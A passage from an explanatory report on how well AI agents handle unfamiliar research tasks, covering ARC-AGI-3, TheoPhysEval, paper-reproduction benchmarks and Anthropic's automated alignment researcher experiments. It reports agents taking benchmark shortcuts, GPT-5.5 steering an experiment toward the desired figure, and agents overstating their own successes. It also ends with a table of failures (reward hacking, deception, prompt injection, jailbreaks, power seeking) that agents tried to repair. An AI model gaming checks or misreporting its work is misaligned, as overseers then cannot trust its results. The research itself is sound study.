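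Sharma and colleagues also tested what the weaker models lacked. They first gave three of these models written advice from the stronger agents' work, which was to use a generator, build reusable parts and test those parts. In a separate condition, they added a small library of working Python code for building generators, with no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each model solved.

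| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method when given the code, but could not write the code from a description. Haiku could do neither. Allowing more test runs also helped the stronger models, but Haiku stayed near zero. If a laboratory's agents struggle with a new kind of alignment experiment, a working example might therefore help them more than an explanation of the method, provided they are capable enough to adapt it.

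The strong agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and the interpreter reliably showed whether the result worked. Many alignment experiments allow something similar, since an agent can write them in Python and run them. But no program can check whether a good result on an honesty test also applies to a much more capable system.

### Games without instructions

The coding agents at least knew what they were supposed to produce, but in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games, the player must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of how well AI systems adapt to new problems, employed its own game designers to make the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The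 games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The designers also tried to make them unlike existing games and unlike each other. To test this, they checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

A player's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it takes. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A system beats the benchmark if it matches this baseline on average across private games it has not seen before. This standard is somewhat higher than the average person's performance, because each median excludes people who failed the level. But only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time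 between them. Completing only the easy first level earns very little. Opus 4.7 did so in one game and scored 2.04 per cent for it.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent overall on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs and found that the models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves playing it that way. This resembles the bias McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4's deciphered messages.

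In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for its moves to work anyway. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. An alignment researcher can make the same mistake when a method works in one experiment for a different reason than they think.

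Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent on 17 November, by which time models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97 per cent. But one new model, Inkling 2 Small from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the previous generation of ARC puzzles in November and only 2.55 per cent on the games.

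Part of the rise came from the scaffold. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two using Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent with the standard scaffold, so most of the improvement since spring came from the model, and the Provider Adapter added about 37 points.

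Keeping that reasoning also mattered more than increasing it. At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard scaffold and 98 per cent with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter when the reasoning setting was "none". These differences fit the hypothesis that a model can seem to lack ability when it actually lacks context, since Astra had to continue without conclusions it had already reached. An agent on a weeks-long research project faces a similar problem whenever its scaffold discards what it learned earlier.

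It is harder to tell how much of the model's own improvement came from general ability and how much from practice on similar games. Developers cannot train on the private games, but they could generate many others in the same format and train on those. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which digits stand for colours. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra contains no evidence on whether OpenAI trained on similar games.

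Practice of this kind would make the result weaker evidence of general ability, but still relevant to alignment research. It would mean that developers had made up for a lack of human examples with generated ones, and that the skills carried over to games the model had never seen. Useful alignment problems would be harder to generate, because many of them can't be scored automatically as games can.

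Astra also played in a way that resembles the coding agents' solution. It invented a compact, algebra-like notation for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate test with a scaffold that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

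That last program is close to what scientists do when they test a theory. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. There is also no matched test of Astra on familiar games, so we cannot tell how much unfamiliarity still hurts its performance. Its result does show that a model can now learn rules it has never seen, with less trial and error than most people need, if the environment responds reliably to its actions.

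### New calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses problems much closer to research than esoteric languages or abstract games are. It contains 50 unpublished problems from physicists, who had either solved them in their notes or adapted them from recent papers. Each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need much longer.

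One problem is to calculate how long a certain kind of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime takes to reach a turning point in the release of information. An earlier paper had solved a version of this problem in five dimensions. A physicist has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them without breaking down at points where they become infinite. One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to solve the new problem.

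Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five agents, once with web search and once without. The agents could write and run code both times. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved.

| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
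| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost less than three dollars per problem on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. Even in a field with exact answers, the answer key contained errors that the researchers found only because a strong model's answers differed from it. If an agent and an expert reached different conclusions about the safety of a new model, nobody could settle the matter by repeating a comparable calculation.

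These problems required new answers but did not come from a thin literature. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to extend an existing result. Removing web search made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas from earlier papers. For one problem, a person could not interpret the notation without looking up the paper it came from. The researchers conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They ran each agent only once in each condition, so small differences, such as Astra's three-problem difference, may be due to chance. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so answers could have leaked to a model's developer.

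The agents sometimes made mistakes by following a precedent too closely. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the earlier paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without converting them to four dimensions. On another problem, Opus took its starting values from a published paper even though the question specified different ones. It did not make this mistake without web access. An alignment researcher who asks an agent to vary a published experiment should therefore check that the agent has changed everything the new question requires.

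With web search, Astra failed on only one problem, which no agent solved. The agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, reasoning backwards from a result to an unknown cause. The solution also involved bending the usual meaning of some terms. The researchers kept the problem because physicists sometimes face the same situation, with slightly imprecise data and no statement of the underlying law. One problem can't support a general conclusion, but alignment researchers often have to reason in this direction, from a model's behaviour to its cause.

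The benchmark begins at a late stage of research, after a physicist has constructed a theory, found an interesting question about it and turned that question into something calculable. Chandra and colleagues report that agents are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and that agents asked to propose problems tend to dwell on details a physicist would find dull. The researchers base these impressions on their own experience and conversations and did not measure them. Such weaknesses may help explain why, by October 2026, agents working alone had produced new proofs of major open problems in mathematics but no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. If the agents' judgment in physics really is poor, scarce precedent is probably not the reason, just as it probably isn't in philosophy.

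## Benchmarks on recent research code: writing, reproducing and extending it

Most experimental alignment research runs on machine-learning code, so benchmarks built from recent machine-learning papers resemble it more than tests using ciphers, games or physics calculations do. Benchmark designers take a published paper, hide a few lines of its code, the whole program or the idea behind the paper, and ask a model to supply what is missing. Many of the tasks involve a method that is new to the models, because the code appeared after their knowledge cutoffs, but few are in areas with little published work, since thousands of similar papers exist.

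### Filling in missing code

*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) removes 212 pieces from the code for 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025. A model reads the paper and writes the missing piece, which counts as correct if it passes tests. Longer pieces count for more in the score. The best of 32 models scored below 40 per cent.

A model could pass such tests by remembering the code, without understanding the paper. To see how much this mattered, Hua and colleagues looked up when each project's public code repository began. Thirteen of the 20 began after January 2025, the latest cutoff of any model in the study, so no model can have trained on them. Every model scored lower on those 13 papers than on the full set. The full set includes the 13, which makes the drop look smaller than the difference behind it. If every paper had equal weight, then

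score on all 20 − score on the 13 = 7/20 × (score on the other 7 − score on the 13)

and a drop of three points would mean that the models did about 8.6 points worse on the newer papers than on the older ones.

Models may remember the older repositories from training, which would explain that difference. The newer papers may also be harder, perhaps because they build on more earlier work or have larger codebases. If memory is the cause, scores should drop more for models with later cutoffs, because more of the seven older repositories were public in time for their training. Scores shouldn't drop at all for a model whose data ended before December 2023, when none of the 20 repositories existed. If newer papers are harder, every model's score should drop, whatever its cutoff. Every model's score did drop, but memory could also have lowered the scores of models with cutoffs during 2024, so the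 result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Another comparison of this kind found almost no difference in machine learning. In *Reconstruction* (2026), models try to recover a paper's research idea from the works it cites. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 15.4 on papers from before its cutoff and 12.0 on later ones, with a spread of two to three points around each figure. On machine-learning papers, it scored 8.3 before the cutoff and 8.1 after.

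Hua and colleagues also ran their test without the paper in the prompt. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored up to 30 percentage points higher with the paper than without it, while small models gained nothing or did slightly worse. A model that had memorised the code would have gained little from the paper, so the improvement is good evidence that the strong models were turning a description of an unfamiliar method into working code. It doesn't measure how much the lack of precedent had lowered their scores, because a human programmer would also have done worse without the paper. Nobody could have known which of several reasonable formulas the authors had chosen.

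*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tools for helping a model implement an algorithm from a paper. Its 100 tasks come from 36 papers on language processing published in 2024. In each task, the model had to write one function for an existing codebase, and it always received the paper's own description of the algorithm. In some runs, it could also search the rest of the paper and the works cited there. In others, it could search the codebase and the web, and compile its program to find errors. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

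| What the model could use | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the algorithm only | 7 | 4 |
| Description, full paper and cited works | 5 | 2 |
| Description, codebase, web and compiler | 32 | 26 |
| All of these | 39 | 27 |

More literature did not help on its own. Even with only the description, the models' code followed the algorithms fairly well, and its steps matched a reference outline with an average score of 0.73 out of 1. The models mostly lacked information about the codebase, such as which helper functions it contained and what inputs those functions expected. This fits the hypothesis that missing context causes many failures that look like missing precedent, although some of the gain may have come from the compiler, which let the models catch mistakes.

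### Running the authors' code

The simplest way to reproduce a paper is to run its released code. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives that code, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in late 2025 with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 78 per cent. After the team behind the leaderboard corrected some grading errors by hand, the score rose to 95.5 per cent, and the team declared the benchmark solved. About nine-tenths of the model's apparent failures had therefore come from the scaffold and the grading.

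In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, for example, an agent could read the answer from a file left by an earlier run. These problems had been hard to notice while agents were too weak to reach them. The researchers repaired the benchmark and added ten tasks, and the best agent solved all 39 in the new version. They also assembled 19 tasks, mostly from fields missing from the original, such as physics, engineering and economics. Two of the 12 agents tested solved all 19, and the others solved between 84 and 95 per cent. The agents therefore did nearly as well in other fields, as long as they had working code.

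The best scaffold depended on the model. GPT-5.4 solved 51 per cent of the repaired tasks with CORE-Agent and 95 per cent with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. A laboratory that gets poor results with one scaffold may therefore learn very little about the model.

These high scores come from a favourable selection of papers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, point out that CORE-Bench draws on Code Ocean, a site for research code that others can rerun, so its projects are more likely than most to work. The agents were also poor at judging their own answers. In repeated runs, five agents got 93 per cent of the tasks right but reported average confidence of only 32 per cent. Their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so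 someone supervising many such agents would need another way to decide which results to check.

### Rebuilding a method from its paper

Agents find reproduction much harder when they don't have the authors' code. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, agents had to write their own code for 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and rerun the experiments. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to write more than 8,300 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*. The best agent scored 21.0 per cent. On a subset of the papers, human experts scored 41 per cent and the best agent scored 27 per cent.

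Later scores are much higher, but many come from an easier version of the test called Code-Dev. Full grading is expensive because the graders must run each submission. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes Code-Dev as a cheaper version that skips this step and has a language model read the code and mark each requirement as met or unmet. On Code-Dev, *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a score of 73.7 for a system built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 45.1 to 63.2 for several earlier systems and 73.5 for a competing one. It also lists 19.8 for a basic agent, but that figure comes from the original PaperBench report, when the agent ran on an older Claude model. The gap between 19.8 and 73.7 therefore reflects better models as well as better scaffolds.

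Code can look right to a reader and still crash or produce a different result from the published one, so a Code-Dev score of 73.7 does not mean that agents can replicate three-quarters of a paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obtain the published result.

The benchmark uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Each paper has one number for the agent to reproduce, a tolerance around it, and a budget of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most machine-learning experiments. One paper, for example, describes a more efficient way to adapt a model that links images to text. The agent had to run its own experiment and come within the tolerance of the paper's 79.42 per cent accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced every reported number back to the run that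 produced it. Three people also graded the runs, with one person grading each run, and mostly agreed with the model's verdicts.

Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the papers by what their authors had released. They ran each of four agents once on each paper, and the table shows the best agent's result in each group.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
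| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| No code | 33 | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

A lack of precedent could explain the fall from 41 to 15 per cent, since an agent without the code has less to follow. But it also has more to do, and papers without code may be harder for other reasons. The agents may also have trained on some of the released code, which would raise the scores in the first two groups. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, the difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

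The first group is more puzzling because the agents had everything they needed, and the best one still failed on 20 of 34 papers. Across all 400 attempts, only 73 succeeded. In 76 others, the agent ran a faithful experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Random variation or different hardware may explain some of those misses, but nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines to check. In 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, such as a different trained model from the one in the paper.

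The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually made such a check before using much computing time. Failed attempts had time left, using on average only 29 per cent of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, agents used 6 per cent of the budget and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

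Neither scarce precedent nor difficult checking explains this mistake well. The training data surely contains a great deal of advice about testing one part of a program before building the next, and the agents could easily have checked their result against the number in the paper but did not. The two stronger agents made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones, so it may fade as models improve, but they measured the wrong file no less often.

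The agents' own reports sometimes overcounted and sometimes undercounted their successes. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 when the auditor confirmed only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 of its 27. An attempt cost about $12 on average, so a laboratory could afford thousands, but it would then have to identify the successful ones.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these results don't show what the best agents can do. In an earlier effort that the paper cites, a human researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent. Those papers were different from the ones given to the agents, and the researcher didn't have the same budget limits.

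### Specialised scientific software

UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests the strongest models in a similar way, but with less common software. It covers 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had to rebuild an experiment in specialist software such as Ansys HFSS, a commercial program for simulating electromagnetic fields. UniPat AI then deleted all the results, reran each submission and graded only what the rerun produced.

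The best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 experiments, or 14 per cent. For 71 of them, no agent achieved a full reproduction. A full reproduction required more than 90 per cent of the marks, and a typical task had 38 criteria, so a few mistakes could rule it out. The agents' average marks ranged from 28 to 59 per cent, much higher than their rates of full reproduction.

The agents often got a long way in setting up and running the simulation, then failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim. Scarce precedent may be partly to blame, since far fewer people write antenna simulations than Python programs, but the pattern suggests that the agents also had trouble checking their results. A simulation can run smoothly and produce plausible numbers for the wrong physical system, and recognising this takes knowledge of the field. The test includes no equally hard experiments in familiar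 software, so we can't tell how much the unfamiliar programs hurt the agents' performance.

*Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1* (2026) contains 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, each with a program to check the result. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 10.5 per cent. Scientists had proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers left out those that leading models already solved easily. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary scientific work an agent could do. They are more useful for comparing models, and Opus 5 solved almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.8.

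### Improving on published methods

A researcher also has to come up with ideas to try. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five highly rated papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods it was meant to beat. An agent had to beat those older methods with an idea of its own. An earlier benchmark, MLRC-Bench, had taken similar problems from research competitions.

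An agent built on GPT-5 tried each problem three times and beat the older methods in one of its 15 runs. In that run, which was about explaining a model's predictions on data that changes over time, the agent's method scored 0.589 on one measure, against 0.463 for the published method, but did worse than the best older method on a second measure. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in its developer's own scaffold, were also unreliable, and on average reached 24 and 62 per cent of the published methods' scores, respectively. All three models are now about a year old or more, so the results are from an early stage.

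The study also tested why the agents failed, and found that carrying out an idea was a greater obstacle for them than having one. Another 12 hours and $10 of model use did not improve the best runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the central idea of the missing method, without any code, which should have helped a lot if the agent had mainly lacked ideas. On one problem it did about as well as before. On another, which involved generating artificial experience for a learning program, the agent described the idea correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and it scored 71 against the published method's 4,101. The hint does seem to have helped on a third problem, splitting up the text of materials-science papers. There the agent reached 83 per cent of the published score, compared with 49 per cent in its best run without a hint, but it still did not beat the older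 methods.

The ideas the agents did have were very similar. One problem was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, the agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined a small trainable add-on to the model with a penalty for changing important weights. The researchers suspect that the agents were often following the older methods in the supplied code. This reliance on precedent is harder to notice than an outright failure, because each proposal looks reasonable on its own. A laboratory that asked many such agents for alignment ideas might get the same idea from all of them.

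The table lists these benchmarks. Their scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty, strictness and the models tested.

| Benchmark | Date | Precedent for the task | Check | Reported score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 2024 | Authors' own code supplied | Questions with known answers | 42% (Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, late 2025) | 100% (repaired version, 2026) |
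| SciReplicate-Bench | April 2025 | New method, surrounding code supplied | Tests | 39% | — |
| ResearchCodeBench | June 2025 | New method, described in the prompt | Tests | Below 40% | — |
| PaperBench, full | April 2025 | Paper supplied, code withheld | Rerun, then detailed criteria | 21.0% | — |
| PaperBench, code only | April 2025 | Paper supplied, code withheld | A model reads the code | 19.8% (basic agent, 2025) | 73.7% (2026) |
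| RECLAIM | September 2026 | Paper supplied, code for two-thirds | A model audits the logs | 41%, 27% and 15% by group | — |
| PaperBenchX | October 2026 | Paper supplied, specialised software | Rerun, then detailed criteria | 14% | — |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | August 2026 | Specialised workflows | Tests | 30.0% (Opus 5) | — |
| ResearchGym | 2026 | Older methods supplied, new answer needed | The papers' own scoring scripts | 6.7% of runs beat older methods | — |

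Agents do best when they have working code and a question with a definite answer, even in a field that is new to the benchmark. They do worse when they must rebuild an experiment and check for themselves that it is right. If precedent were the only limit, the agents in the first group of RECLAIM papers should have done far better.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

AI agents might learn better research habits through practice. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 practice tasks made from 100 well-known papers. Software removes a results figure from a paper, and the agent has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to produce that figure from its own experiment. Many of the original experiments were far too large for these limits, so the agent must design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

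No simple test can show whether the agent has done this well, so Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a marking scheme for each task without seeing the missing figure, and GPT-5.5 used the scheme to grade each attempt. GPT-5.5 could see the original figure and could read and rerun the agent's code. It gave marks for supporting the paper's claim, testing the method the paper describes and not cheating, among other things. Falck and colleagues used these grades to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks. They named the trained model Faraday.

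Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per cent of the 68 held-out tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Its average score on these tasks was 6 per cent higher than Claude's and 8 per cent higher than GPT-5.5's. It also beat both models on 73 per cent of the training tasks, but this is weaker evidence because it had been trained on them.

Faraday used GPT-5.5 to write code, so the comparison is between GPT-5.5 working alone and GPT-5.5 directed by a small, specially trained model. It does not show that the small model is better at every part of the task. When Falck and colleagues trained the same small model without GPT-5.5 as a tool, it did worse and its training eventually broke down. They also repeatedly rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions to address its mistakes, but this made little difference. Faraday had learned something from practice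 that GPT-5.5 did not get from written advice. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that when two models worked in obscure programming languages, working code helped them far more than a description of the method.

One practice task shows what Faraday had learned. It had to train a small network to produce a regular rhythm, and at first the training failed. Faraday's coding tool started setting the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing the claim. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network towards the desired behaviour from the start, then selected a version that happened to show it.

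The evidence that the grades are reliable is limited. Human experts ranked some of the attempts, and their rankings agreed only weakly with the grader's (0.19 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The experts did not agree much with each other either (0.30), and the researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of the grader disagreed. In a second study, experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 sets of attempts where the grader had put it well ahead. This supports the grader's clearest verdicts, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday's work on average. Faraday had also trained on this grader's marks, so part of its lead may come from learning what the grader rewards.

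Every agent did worse on more recent papers, as in ResearchCodeBench. The papers here date from 1990 to 2026, so most came out well before the models' cutoffs. Falck and colleagues offer two guesses: people have written less about recent papers, which would be an effect of scarce precedent, and recent experiments need more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down. The scores cannot separate these explanations. The untrained Qwen model's score dropped the most on recent papers, so training may have reduced the penalty, at least on papers that Faraday had trained on.

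These results suggest that developers can make up for a lack of records showing how researchers reached their results. Falck and colleagues are certain that no leading model has trained on such records for the figures in these papers. Faraday needed only finished papers, a result to hide and a grader that was right often enough. Falck and colleagues estimate that three large conferences could supply 36,000 such tasks a year. Alignment researchers publish far fewer papers, but many of their experiments could be turned into tasks in the same way, and Faraday's results on the held-out tasks suggest that habits learned in one field can carry over to another.

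It is less clear that the same training would help with questions nobody has answered. To move toward such questions, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 change either the data or the claim in ten of the papers. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 altered tasks, but nobody had checked the grader against human judgment on tasks of this kind. A real investigation would also have no original figure for the grader to use.

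Some published results are wrong, so a larger collection of tasks would also include errors, and a grader that rewards agreement with the original figure would train agents to reproduce them. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing well-regarded, highly cited papers. Such papers would be much harder to identify in alignment, a young field where researchers still disagree about which results are sound.

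## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

An agent working on an open alignment problem has no published result to reproduce, but it can still get useful feedback if someone has built a way to score its attempts. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave agents several such problems. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), chose methods, ran experiments and decided what to try next.

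People had already written about all of these problems, and each was easy to score. The agents were therefore likely to succeed whether models are usually limited by a lack of precedent or by difficulty checking results. The experiments are more informative about how the agents used earlier work and what happened when the researchers took some of it away or made the scoring worse.

### Learning from a weak teacher

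Wen and colleagues asked agents to find a better way to train a strong model (four billion weights) on labels from a weak one (half a billion). In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better, and the agents never saw the correct answers.

They scored each method by performance gap recovered. This measure takes the accuracy gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, and gives the fraction of it that the method closes. A student as accurate as its teacher, the weak model, scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The score depends on the size of the gap, so one extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 when the gap is 20 points but 0.2 when it is five.

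Methods were scored by the share of the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling that the student closed. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. If the weak model scored 60 and the ceiling was 80, the researchers would have raised the student's score to 64.6 and the agents would have raised it to 79.4.

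The people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and have them scored as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Part of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to suit those examples. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

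The agents' methods were new combinations of familiar parts. In one method, which recovered 0.75 of the gap, an agent examined the strong model's internal representation of each training example. It kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted those representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and trained the strong model only on those. Comparing an example with its nearest neighbours is a decades-old technique, although Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien". The agents routinely combined skills they had learned separately, which small models trained on artificial tasks often failed to do.

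The nine agents needed some help to explore widely. Each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much each training example counts. A second team without these directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team made much less progress than the first, though it still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had.

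More detailed guidance seemed to hurt performance. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many again involved self-training, and many that sounded well founded did not work. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had run a small test of an idea's main assumption. These observations come from development runs, not controlled comparisons.

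### Moving the methods to new problems

A method that exploits the quirks of one dataset would be little use for supervising advanced AI. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on different tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics questions were correct and whether code was correct. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

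A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on helpful replies. The method uses the weak model's confidence and the strong model's preference to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, retrains the strong model and repeats. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

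The strong model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect their measurement was too crude, because they asked for a one-letter choice without letting the model reason first. That may be right, but they tested only one method. Scarce precedent does not explain the disappointing result, since the agents had already found a method that worked in its original setting. The score on small models was a poor predictor of the result on a large one.

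### Repairing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems, covering sycophancy and nine other alignment failures. They dropped the word "reliably" from the study's earlier title and limited the claim to well-characterised failures.

Each run began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to earlier methods, with enough detail to reproduce them. Five AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on one failure in parallel. In each round, an AAR read the guide and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few possible methods and wrote a short paper on the one it preferred. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules. The AAR then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored that model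 and posted the result for all five AARs to read. The next round started with an empty context and a file of notes on what the AAR had already tried. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

The rules barred the AARs from using benchmark questions or training the small model on a stronger model's answers, so they had to find a better way to train it rather than pass on Claude's own behaviour.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated a closed fraction, which is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

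(trained model's score − original model's score) ÷ (perfect score − original model's score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.85 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed 0.75 of the gap between its starting score and the maximum. This measure resembles performance gap recovered, but its upper end is a perfect score, which a small model may be unable to reach.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63, but their geometric mean is

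(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

If a model failed to improve on even one benchmark, its overall score was zero, so an AAR could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed for each failure, using the figures in Chen and colleagues' earlier version.

| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
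| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicted its own beliefs under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Wrote differently about people from different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it should not | 57% |
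| Power seeking | Took covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

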